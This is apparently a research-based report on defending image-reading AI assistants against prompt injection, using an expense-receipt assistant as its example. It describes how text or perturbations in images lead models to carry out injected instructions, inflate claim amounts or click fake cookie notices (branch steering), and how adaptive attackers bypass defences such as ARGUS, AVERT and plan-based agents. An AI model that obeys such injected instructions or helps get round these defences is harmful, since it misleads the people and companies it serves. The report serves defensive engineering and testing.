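Noise and JPEG compression can disrupt adversarial perturbations, but instructions written as text in an image are harder to destroy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, halving the image's resolution and then restoring it stopped nearly all attacks on GPT-5.5, but attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best at reading small and faint lettering. Resizing can also reveal an instruction that wasn't visible before.

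*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences on Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each hostile image had black text on a white background beside the original picture, and the text told the model to ignore other instructions and print random strings.

| Defence | Attacker's instruction carried out | Correct answers, attacked images | Correct answers, clean images | Extra time per image |
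|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% | None |
| Warning in the system prompt | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% | 6 milliseconds |
| Random noise | 7.6% | 34.3% | 46.8% | 1 millisecond |
| Training against injections | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% | None |
| Image-editing model that removes the text | 0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 12.9 seconds |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 3 milliseconds |

The editing model did best at restoring correct answers to attacked images, but at 13 seconds per image it is too slow for many applications. The attacks were also easy to remove, because each was in a white block beside a photo and could be erased without altering the photo. On a receipt, the model would have to distinguish the injected lines from the genuine ones.

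Diffusion purification adds noise to the image, then uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean version. In *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested it against perturbations on four open models, and it stopped every attack. But on three of the models it preserved only 68% to 69% of normal performance, averaged over 13 benchmarks. The losses were largest on documents, charts and web pages, because the reconstruction erases fine text. A receipt assistant with this defence might not be able to read the total.

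### Marking images as untrusted

The easiest way to change the model's behaviour is to add a sentence to the system prompt saying that text in images is data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this cut the attack success rate from 85% to 14% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 47% to 36% on GPT-5.5. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL carried out the attacker's instruction more often when told to ignore all instructions in the image, in 31.5% of cases instead of 25.1%. They suggest that such warnings may draw the model's attention to the injected text. Developers can't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another.

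Many models already give instructions in images less authority than typed ones. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting harmless instructions, one typed and one in an image. The models followed the typed instruction 2 to 300 times as often as the one in the image, even though they nearly always obeyed an image instruction when it was the only one. The researchers attribute this to training, which teaches models to obey text and to describe pictures.

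One defence against text injections relies on models treating typed text and pictures of text differently. It turns every untrusted document, email or tool result into a picture of its text before the model reads it, while the user's request stays typed. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, this cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 83.1% to 41.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 29.2% to 7.7% on GPT-5.4 mini. The effect on normal tasks varied by model. The share of user tasks that Grok 4.3 completed fell from 87.1% to 72.7%, and two small models lost 9 to 10 percentage points on programming tasks, where every character matters.

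Zhang and colleagues state that their defence does not protect against image attacks, since those are already images. It might weaken a mixed-input attack by making the model less likely to obey the accompanying message, but their threat model excludes hostile images.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool results. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) extended this training to images. Each of its 7,192 examples combined a rule in the system prompt, such as a required number of paragraphs, with a user request that was either compatible with the rule or in conflict with it. A program checked the output and rewarded the model for following the request if it was compatible with the rule, and for following the rule otherwise.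 The researchers trained two small open models on typed requests, on pictures of the same requests, or on an equal mixture of both.

The training made the models more resistant to jailbreaks even though the examples contained no safety data. On the smaller model, pictures of harmful requests succeeded 28% of the time before training, 9.8% after text-only training, 8.5% after image training and 0% after mixed training. For requests split between picture and text, mixed training reduced the rate from 29% to 5.4%. But when the text in the image was also mirrored, attacks on the larger model succeeded less often with a safety prompt alone (10.6%) than with both the prompt and mixed training (15.3%).

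These results don't carry over directly to the restaurant's hostile receipt, because the user was the attacker in these jailbreak tests. In training, Sansoterra and colleagues prompted the model to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input. In an expense system, that would give a line printed by the restaurant the same priority as the employee's request, though an explicit rule in the system prompt would still override it.

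Training that rewards a model for following harmless instructions in pictures could make prompt injection through images easier. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such instructions weakens a model's preference for typed ones. An instruction hierarchy for uploaded documents would need a separate, lower rank for third-party images.

In Lu and colleagues' comparison, training directly against injections cut the attack's success rate to 2.3%, but it also reduced correct answers on clean images from 49.6% to 40.7%, the lowest accuracy in their table.

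### Steering a model's internal activity

As a language model generates each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues recorded these while a model followed either the user's instruction or an injected one. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with almost perfect accuracy in most layers. The classifier also gave them a direction *v* in which to push the activations *a*:

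a′ = a + αv

Here α sets the strength of the shift, and *v* is the direction towards following the user's instructions. Too strong a shift makes the model less accurate, so ARGUS uses the smallest one that should work once the model has generated the first token. It also searches for a direction that does little harm to correct answers.

ARGUS works in three stages. An early layer checks whether the image seems to contain an instruction, and if so, the software steers the middle layers. A late layer then checks whether the model is still following the attacker's instruction, and if it is, the answer is replaced with a refusal. Clean images rarely trigger the first stage, which is why accuracy on them stayed at 49.6%. Only 0.1% of attacks succeeded, but the test attacks all had the same conspicuous format and nearly the same wording, so the result is little evidence of how well ARGUS handles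 faint lettering and no evidence of how well it handles perturbations.

AVERT, the method from Nguyen and colleagues, deals with perturbations that force a particular output. The model first answers normally. The software compares its internal values with typical values for clean images and finds the directions in which they differ most. It then asks how much less likely the answer becomes when those directions are removed, using the average of

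log p(yₜ) − log p′(yₜ)

over the three tokens *y*ₜ whose probability falls furthest, where *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities before and after removal. A large fall suggests that the answer depended on something abnormal in the image.

AVERT also checks how likely the same answer would be if the user had asked something unrelated, such as the capital of France. The answer "£31" should become very unlikely, but a tool call forced by the image may stay likely. If either test raises an alarm, the model answers again with the abnormal directions removed.

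Nguyen and colleagues compared AVERT with other defences on four open models. In the table, each range runs from the lowest model's result to the highest, and performance is an average over 13 benchmarks:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86–90% | 100% |
| Diffusion purification | 0% | 68–89% |
| Masking the 5% of image tokens with the most influence | 0.1–1.8% | 80–95% |
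| ASTRA, an earlier steering method | 2–82% | 74–102% |
| AVERT | 0.1–0.6% | 96–99% |

The effectiveness of steering can vary widely between models. ASTRA stopped nearly every attack on LLaVA, but over 80% of attacks still worked on the two Qwen models. AVERT's balance between stopping attacks and preserving performance depends on the share of clean answers the developer lets it flag. The main tests aimed for at most 5%. In a separate test with one type of attack on one model, AVERT stopped only 78.6% of attacks with a limit of 0.25%. With a limit of 30%, it stopped 99.8% but preserved only 82.5% of performance.

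ARGUS and AVERT need access to the model's internal values, so a company that uses a commercial model through an interface would depend on the provider to build in a similar defence.

### Permissions and confirmation

Least privilege means giving an application only the access its task requires. This limits the damage a successful injection can do but doesn't make the model harder to fool, so an attack success rate based on the model's output won't measure this benefit.

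For actions the assistant does need, limits have to apply across cases as well as to each one. A £100 cap on each automatic claim limits the loss from one malicious receipt to £100, but an attacker with 50 receipts could still take £5,000. A cap on the daily total would prevent this, but would delay some honest claims at the end of a busy trip.

User confirmation works best when the requested action is unrelated to the task, as in the calendar demonstration. An employee filing an expense claim expects a request to confirm it, so a wrong amount is easy to approve. To help the employee catch the error, the confirmation screen would have to show the amount beside the receipt or, better, beside the card payment.

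NVIDIA also recommends rollback, the ability to undo an action. A company can hold a claim for a day before paying it, but it can't recall a sent email. When an agent goes wrong, the OWASP AI Exchange advises revoking its credentials or isolating its session rather than relying on it to stop when told, since it may continue acting while staff investigate.

### Fixing the plan before reading the image

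A more ambitious approach is to decide what an agent will do before it reads any untrusted input. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out the underlying principle that once an agent has read such input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and it proposes agents with deliberately limited capabilities.

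To apply the principle, a developer first lists the actions that could do harm, such as filing a claim or sending a message. The developer then finds every point where outside content reaches the model, which for the receipt assistant is the uploaded image, and removes every route by which that content could choose one of the listed actions. The assistant can still file claims, but only at the employee's request. It can no longer accept a request such as "do whatever this letter says", because the letter would then be choosing the action.

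Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is a detailed design of this kind. It combines two older ideas, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on it. Willison's "dual LLM" proposal from 2023 protects the sequence of actions, and labels called capabilities protect the data that passes between them. For a receipt, it could work like this:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools, but not the image. It writes a short program that reads the merchant, date and total, then files a claim.
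2. A separate, quarantined model reads the receipt and supplies the three values. It can't add or change a step in the program.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow a total from a receipt to go into a claim, but forbid an address from a receipt as the recipient of an email.

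A hidden instruction to email the employee's calendar fails because the program contains no email step and the quarantined model can't add one. But if the attacker makes the quarantined model report £310 instead of £31, the program files a claim for £310. CaMeL then depends on its policy, which could hold back any claim whose total doesn't match the card payment.

### When an agent has to see the screen first

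A computer-use agent normally chooses each click from a new screenshot, so untrusted content can influence every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose planner writes out the possibilities in advance, without seeing the screen.

The plan might have the agent close a cookie notice if one is visible and otherwise continue to the search box. When the plan runs, a quarantined vision-language model describes the screen. Another model compares the description with the condition in the plan and returns true or false. Ordinary software then selects the matching branch, and nothing on the screen can add a new one. The vision-language model also finds the coordinates for each click.

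These plans are long because they must cover screens the planner never sees. They averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half the steps were fallbacks that went unused in a given run. The agent needed 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one, while a similar design that called the planner at every step needed 29.6 times as many.

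The defence made the agent much less useful. Foerster and colleagues measured this on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks. An unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent completed 109 tasks. The protected version completed 57% of those when it had five attempts at each, and 28% when it had one. The five-attempt figure assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt and that failed attempts do no damage. The second assumption wouldn't hold for an agent that files a claim on each attempt.

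The researchers report that a smaller open model completed 29.0% of all tasks with the protection and 24.4% without it, but the protected agent had three attempts at each task. Its success rate on a single attempt, calculated from their figures, was 22.0%, slightly below the unprotected score.

An attacker can also choose among the branches that already exist in the agent's plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. The plan told the agent to find a cookie notice and click on it, so the agent clicked on the banner and went to the attacker's website without departing from the plan.

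CaMeL originally relied on security policies to stop such data attacks, but policies are hard to write for clicks. Software can check an email's recipient, but a click's coordinates alone don't show whether it will close a notice or confirm a payment. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the vision-language model's answer against the page's underlying structure, which stopped the fake notice in simple banners but not in more elaborate ones. A second model used as a checker couldn't reliably catch fake notices without also rejecting legitimate content. Even a strict version with many false alarms missed an attack that used a perturbation in the banner.

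A fixed plan suits a receipt assistant with three fields and one action much better than it suits an agent with access to the whole screen. The assistant's plan is short, and its tool calls have clear meanings that a policy can check.

### Why tests with fixed attacks overstate protection

Most of the low success rates above come from attacks whose designers didn't know about the defence. Chen and colleagues, for example, optimised their images against unprotected models and then added each defence. A 5% success rate in that test means that 5% of those images still worked, but a real attacker could keep changing an image until it got through the defence.

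In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time. The originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for the majority of these defences. The study wasn't specifically about images, but any defence tested only on a fixed list of attacks has the same problem.

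Two of the defences above have been tested against attacks designed for them. Zhang and colleagues tested their picture-rendering defence with automated searches and 144 hours of work by human experts. On GPT-5.4 mini, fixed attacks in user-supplied documents never succeeded against the defence, but the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time. On AgentDojo, the success rate rose from 7.7% for fixed attacks to 31.0% for adaptive ones, though the adaptive tests covered only some of the tasks. The defence still helped considerably, since adaptive attacks on plain text succeeded 100% of the time in the document tests and 83.3% on AgentDojo.

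Nguyen and colleagues attacked AVERT with full knowledge of how it works. On Qwen2-VL, where ordinary attacks had succeeded 0.6% of the time, perturbations designed to survive the removal step succeeded 23% to 26% of the time. When the researchers also tried to evade AVERT's detection, success fell to between 0% and 15%, because those images seldom worked even on an unprotected model. The tests used only 12 images in one setting and 48 in the other, and a better search might find images that both work and escape detection.

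The only result for ARGUS is against fixed attacks, so its 0.1% doesn't show that it is safer than AVERT, whose 26% comes from a much harder test.

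## What secure development practice would have to include

Both defences that researchers tested against adaptive attacks failed some of the time, so the developer of the receipt assistant can't rely on a single filter. Images also add work at every stage of development, because the team has to know what the model received as well as what the employee sent.

### Design: who can supply an image

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong in a system, ideally drawn up before anyone builds it. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with what needs protection and mapping where untrusted data enters. The receipt assistant has to protect the company's money, employees' personal data and the accuracy of claims filed in their names. Images can reach it by several routes:

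| Route | Who controls the picture | Text that arrives with it |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a paper receipt | The restaurant and the employee | The employee's note |
| A receipt sent by email | Anyone who can write to the address | The message, subject line and file name |
| A link to an online receipt | Whoever runs the website, who can change the picture later | The surrounding page |
| A receipt from an earlier claim | Whoever supplied it the first time | Notes the assistant saved |

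The team then diagrams the path of each image and marks the trust boundaries. A photo passes from the phone to the company's server, which decodes, rotates and shrinks it. One copy goes to an OCR filter and another to the model provider, whose software may shrink it again. The model's output enters the finance system. Writing the image's dimensions and format beside each arrow makes it easier to notice that the filter and the model receive different pictures.

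Microsoft treats the software that assembles the prompt as a security boundary and warns that AI systems often fail in the gaps between components. Mixed-input injection exploits the gap between the separate filters and the point where the application combines image and text. The diagram should mark that point, and at least one check should come after it.

A team can also remove some risks at this stage by leaving features out. If the assistant doesn't accept links, nobody can use an image address to make its server send requests to the company's internal network. Microsoft also suggests deciding what the system must never do. Here that might include changing a payee's bank details, approving its own claims, or saving a note because a receipt contains an instruction to do so.

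*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers to manage the risks of functions their system doesn't need. Its example is a multimodal model in a system that uses only one type of input. If a chatbot that answers typed questions about expense policy runs on such a model, its developer should turn off image input.

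### Requirements: rules that a test can fail

The receipt assistant belongs at Level 2 of the AISVS or higher. OWASP intends the standard for design, automated build checks and procurement as well as audits, so the company can write the same requirements into a supplier's contract. It would still need rules of its own for images:

| Rule | Test |
|---|---|
| The filter's copy and the copy sent to the model have identical pixels | Compare the hashes of both copies for every test image |
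| The server rejects images above 50 million pixels before decoding them | Upload a small file that would decode to 400 million pixels |
| The assistant can only draft claims, whatever the model requests | Replace the model with a program that requests forbidden actions |
| A claim that doesn't match the card payment waits for a person | Pair a £310 receipt with a £31 payment |
| An investigator can reconstruct what the server sent to the model | Choose ten old claims and try it |

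Developers can test whether a system blocks forbidden actions without first finding an attack that works. They replace the model with a program that requests a forbidden payment every time, as a completely compromised model might. The test passes only if the surrounding software blocks the request.

Microsoft (2026) warns against treating security policy as a checklist. It argues that AI systems behave differently from run to run, so teams need guidance they can adapt. This is a good reason to avoid rules such as "the model must ignore instructions in images", because a single run can't show whether the model meets them. A usable version would set a number of attack attempts and a maximum success rate. The five rules in the table can be strictly pass or fail because they apply to the conventional software around the model.

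### Build: recording what changes the picture

A library update can change the model's input even if the developer changes no code. For example, a company that updated vLLM to fix the library's rotation error would have changed the input for every photo with a rotation tag. That update would be an improvement, but it would also make earlier test results less reliable.

Developers can control such changes by pinning libraries, which means fixing the exact version that the application uses. For images, the record should also cover software bundled inside a library, such as the copy of FFmpeg in OpenCV, and these settings:

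- the scaling method, its window and the output size
- the background colour behind transparent pixels
- the treatment of rotation tags
- the size and order of tiles, and the rule for selecting video frames
- the format and quality of any recompression

Pinning a software version also preserves its security flaws. A team that pinned vLLM before version 0.14.1 to keep its image processing stable would also have kept the flaw that let a malformed video run commands on the server. The team needs to update regularly and check how each update changes image processing.

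Developers can keep a small set of reference images and store the processed version of each. The set might include one-pixel stripes, a transparent PNG, a photo with a rotation tag and a very wide receipt. After an update, the build software processes the images again and stops if the results differ from the stored versions. A developer then reviews the differences and decides whether to accept them. This comparison can allow some tolerance, because small rounding differences between decoders may be harmless. The filter's copy and the model's copy of an image should match exactly, because a single server can send the same data to both.

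NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommends version tracking for preprocessing tools, but only those that support dataset creation and model training. It gives this task low priority. The receipt assistant's developer may never train a model, so the preprocessing that matters is what happens to each upload.

Automated tools can find some omissions in the code. *Multimodal input without sanitization*, by the security vendor Xygeni, describes a scanner rule that flags models that accept images, audio or video without a suitable guardrail. Xygeni rates the problem as high severity because its scale has no medium level, though it says the conventional rating is medium. A scanner like this could detect a missing image filter, but the developer would still need the hash test to check whether an existing filter receives the right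 pixels.

### Test: image and text, apart and together

Pillar Security's *Insufficient Multimodal Security Testing* lists attack tests that miss images, audio and video as a risk in its own right. It recommends simulated attacks in every format and manual review of high-risk outputs. For mixed inputs, a team also has to test the combinations:

| | Ordinary message | Hostile message |
|---|---|---|
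| **Ordinary receipt** | Measures false alarms and normal accuracy | Measures the effect of the text |
| **Hostile receipt** | Measures the effect of the image | Measures the effect of both |

If the image and the message work independently, the expected success rate for both together is

p(both) = 1 − (1 − p(image)) × (1 − p(text))

If the hostile receipt succeeds 5% of the time, the hostile message succeeds 2% of the time, and the two act independently, an attack using both should succeed about 6.9% of the time. A measured rate of 30% would suggest that each makes the other more effective, and that filters checking each input separately are missing part of the risk.

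The hostile set should include instructions split so that neither half looks suspicious by itself. The ordinary set should include creased receipts, foreign receipts and honest messages with phrases such as "please ignore the earlier receipt".

The team should repeat these tests after any change to the model, the system prompt, an image library or its settings. ETSI requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, and recommends that developers treat a major system update as a new model version. An image library update might not look major, so the developer should list it as a reason to retest.

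### What 300 failed attacks can establish

Suppose the team tries 300 hostile receipts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test is therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, if the company receives 200 hostile images a month, two would succeed each month on average, and at least one would succeed in about 86% of months. The true rate could be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

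Better assurance requires many more tests. The table gives the number of trials, all unsuccessful, needed for different upper bounds:

| Expected successes, at 200 hostile images a month | Upper bound on the success rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two a month | 1% | About 300 |
| One a month | 0.5% | About 600 |
| One a year | 0.042% | About 7,200 |

The trials have to be independent. Running 30 images ten times each gives 300 results but tests only 30 different attacks. Repeated runs can still be useful, because a model may ignore the instructions in an image nine times and follow them on the tenth.

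The bound also assumes that future attacks resemble a random sample of the test images, but an adaptive attacker looks for the exceptions. Suppose one possible wording in 1,000 defeats the assistant. A test of 300 random wordings would include no successful attack 74% of the time. An attacker who tried 1,600 random wordings, the number of queries that Chen and colleagues allowed per task, would find at least one that worked about 80% of the time. The attacker could then print that wording on all 200 receipts.

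In this example, the 1% bound is correct for random wordings, whose true success rate is 0.1%, but it doesn't apply to 200 copies of the one wording that works. More random tests would help somewhat, but an attacker who learns from each failure can search much more efficiently than random testing does.

A development team needs a fixed set of images to detect changes between versions and a separate adaptive test to look for weaknesses. The adaptive testers should know how the defences work and have a stated limit on attempts. A result such as "no success on 100 receipts, with up to 1,600 attempts on each" is more informative than an attack success rate on fixed images, though a more skilled attacker might still succeed. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills but doesn't require them.

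Microsoft advises against dismissing severe risks as unlikely, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. Impact should determine which risks get attention, and likelihood should shape the response. For the receipt assistant, two inflated lunch claims a month may be tolerable if a manager can recover the money, but two changed bank accounts would not be, which is a reason to prevent the assistant from changing account details.

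### Operate: keeping the image the model received

To investigate a suspicious claim, the company needs the original upload, the processed image, the accompanying text, the model's output and the version of every component involved. It should store the processed image without further lossy compression, which would change the pixels again. An uncompressed image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes up 3 million bytes, so 10,000 receipts a month would need about 30 gigabytes.

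Privacy is the harder problem, because every stored copy of a receipt could leak. For systems that retrieve documents, the OWASP AI Exchange advises logging identifiers and hashes instead of text for this reason. An investigator needs the image itself, but a company that already keeps original receipts for its accounts can delete the processed copies sooner.

For example, the company could keep the original and the processed copy for 90 days with restricted access, then delete the processed copy and keep its hash, the settings and the library versions. An investigator could then process the original again and check the result against the hash. This works only if the old software still runs and the settings include any random choices. The 90 days should also be longer than the company normally takes to notice a bad claim.

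The OWASP AI Exchange recommends defining what counts as an incident before deployment. ETSI requires an incident management plan and a recovery plan, and requires companies to test both. For a hostile receipt, a plan might have these steps:

1. Stop automatic filing and send every claim to a person. This limits the damage before anyone has identified the image.
2. Suspend the deletion of logs and images, so that routine clean-up doesn't destroy evidence.
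3. Run the original through the recorded preprocessing steps in an isolated copy of the system. Run the model several times, because one harmless answer doesn't clear the image.
4. Search for related claims by restaurant, sender, processed image and unusual wording.
5. Check whether the assistant saved any notes after reading the image, and restore an earlier version if it did.
6. Tell the affected employee, the finance team and the model provider what is known and what is still a guess.
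7. Add the image to the test set before turning automatic filing back on.

An investigator should be slow to blame the employee named on the claim, who may have photographed a genuine receipt and approved a preview that did not show the hidden text.

### How this compares with process standards

Process standards describe the work a company should do while developing software. NIST's general guide is SP 800-218, the Secure Software Development Framework, which reached version 1.1 in February 2022. The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) was open for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page, updated on 13 April 2026, still described version 1.1 as final.

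NIST published SP 800-218A, its generative AI supplement to version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, in July 2024. It covers building models and integrating them into other software, but excludes deployment and operation. It refers to version 1.1 of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which predates the 2025 and 2026 editions.

Microsoft described its Security Development Lifecycle for AI in February 2026 and promised practical guidance on six areas in the following months. The ETSI standard, EN 304 223 version 2.1.1, dates from December 2025, and ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January. National standards bodies had until 30 September to publish or endorse it and to withdraw conflicting standards.

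| Stage | NIST SP 800-218A | Microsoft's lifecycle for AI | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Include unwanted content in inputs when modelling risks | Threat modelling for AI | Manage the risk of input types the system doesn't need |
| Requirements | Document security requirements for the software | Adaptable guidance with clear examples | Withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs |
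| Build | Track preprocessing tools used for training | Processes for releasing and managing models | Track and secure AI components and their versions |
| Test | Include adversarial samples in training and test data | Test mitigations in real workloads | Test before deployment and rerun model evaluations |
| Operate | Outside its scope | Observability, memory protection and shutdown | Log system and user actions, and plan for incidents |

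ETSI's standard is the most complete for the receipt assistant because it covers operation and distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). But a company could run its adversarial tests with text alone and still claim to have met the requirement on adversarial attacks. The standard also requires logging system actions but doesn't specify that the log must include the processed image, so an auditor would have to decide whether a log without it could support an investigation.

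NIST goes further on inputs in one respect, recommending that software log, analyse and validate all inputs, and clean or discard those with problems. This would support the same-pixels rule if "all inputs" includes the image as the model receives it, but NIST does not specify whether it does. Microsoft's announcement discusses a picture of a raccoon with a monocle that gets past a login system, but that attack depends on poisoned training data, not on an instruction in the picture.

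General standards reasonably leave out image scaling because they have to apply to many systems and remain useful as techniques change. They could still add a short requirement, in keeping with their style, that companies test every type of input separately and in combination, and record any changes made to an input between receipt and use. NIST's draft version 1.2 adds a practice on robust and reliable updates, which would be a natural place to mention updates that change a model's input.

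### Who is responsible for which pixels

NIST describes responsibility as shared among the organisation that produces the model, the one that builds a system with it, and the one that acquires the system. It suggests that they agree on which party is responsible for each practice and how that party will demonstrate compliance. ETSI defines different roles and allows one company to have several. For example, a company that adapts an AI system and runs it for its own employees is both a developer and a system operator.

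Cloud companies already divide some security duties this way. Microsoft lists protection against jailbreaks and attempts to override the system prompt as a responsibility it shares with the customer. "Shared" is a poor answer to a specific question, however, such as who checks an image after the provider has resized it. For the receipt assistant, a clearer division would be:

| Subject | Model provider | Application developer |
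|---|---|---|
| Image processing | Document every change after the image arrives | Control and record every change before sending it |
| Updates | Give notice, and keep old versions available for comparison | Rerun tests before switching |
| Model behaviour | Train against injection and publish results for images separately | Test on the company's own receipts |
| Monitoring inside the model | Build in defences that need internal values | Ask what the provider monitors |
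| Actions | Make tool calls easy to inspect | Limit permissions and check claims against card payments |
| Incidents | Help reconstruct what the model received | Keep evidence, stop claims and inform employees |

If a provider doesn't document how it preprocesses images, the developer can't guarantee that the filter and the model receive the same pixels. The developer can compare hashes only until the image leaves the company's server. For the same reason, the preview may be wrong and the log can't include the final image. A change on the provider's side might appear only as a small shift in test results, which the developer could easily mistake for random variation.

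Developers have partial workarounds. They can shrink images to a size that the provider is unlikely to reduce further, then regularly send test patterns, much as Trail of Bits did, and check whether the replies change. Replies are an indirect measurement, because a model may describe a pattern incorrectly even when its input hasn't changed. Developers can also run an open-weight model and inspect the whole pipeline, but then they have to fix flaws like those in vLLM.

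The ETSI standard gives the developer some leverage, because a system operator that uses a poorly documented component has to justify the decision in writing, assess the risk, add mitigating controls and share the documentation with users. This would arguably apply to a model with undocumented image processing. ETSI also recommends that model developers offer preview access and versioned interfaces. For images, the version number should cover the preprocessing as well as the model's weights. Otherwise, a customer could pin the model version and still get different results when the preprocessing changes.

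Publishing these details would save attackers some work, but attackers can also discover them with test images, so secrecy mostly disadvantages customers who don't have a research team. Providers could also return the processed image on request. Developers could then run the filter and preview on the image the model receives, although an attacker with an account could use the same feature.

Even perfect documentation leaves the provider with some duties. ETSI requires developers to tell system operators about threats the developers can't resolve, and requires operators to tell users about them. Since no provider can rule out prompt injection, an employee who uses the receipt assistant should know that a receipt can contain instructions that change the claim, and that the total needs checking.

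### Cost and adoption

Security specialists widely believe that addressing security early saves money. Booth and colleagues state that doing so earlier generally takes less effort and cost for the same result. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* calls security added during design "much cheaper and less risky" than security added later. Neither passage gives a figure for the saving.

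Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* reports that, in the consultancy's experience, giving teams AISVS questions before or during implementation led to fewer redesigns and less repair work. Blueinfy publishes no numbers or comparison group, and it has a commercial interest in such reviews. The claim is plausible for images, since adding a place to store processed images is easier before launch than after an incident.

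Evidence of adoption is also thin. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, reports that two former officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA had helped persuade hundreds of companies to pledge to build safer products. The pledge concerned software in general, and signing it doesn't show that a company kept it. Products such as Xygeni's scanner show that tools are available, but they don't show how many teams use them. None of these sources gives the number of companies that test their systems with hostile images or keep the processed version of an image.

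By a rough estimate for the receipt assistant, computing costs need not be the main obstacle. The fixed tests, with 300 trials for each of the four combinations of image and text, take 1,200 model calls, which would cost £12 at an assumed price of one penny a call. An adaptive test on 100 receipts, with up to 1,600 attempts on each, takes at most 160,000 calls, or £1,600. These figures exclude any extra models that rewrite or score the attacks. Staff time to design the tests, review flagged receipts and investigate changes is probably the larger expense, but the available sources give no figure for it.
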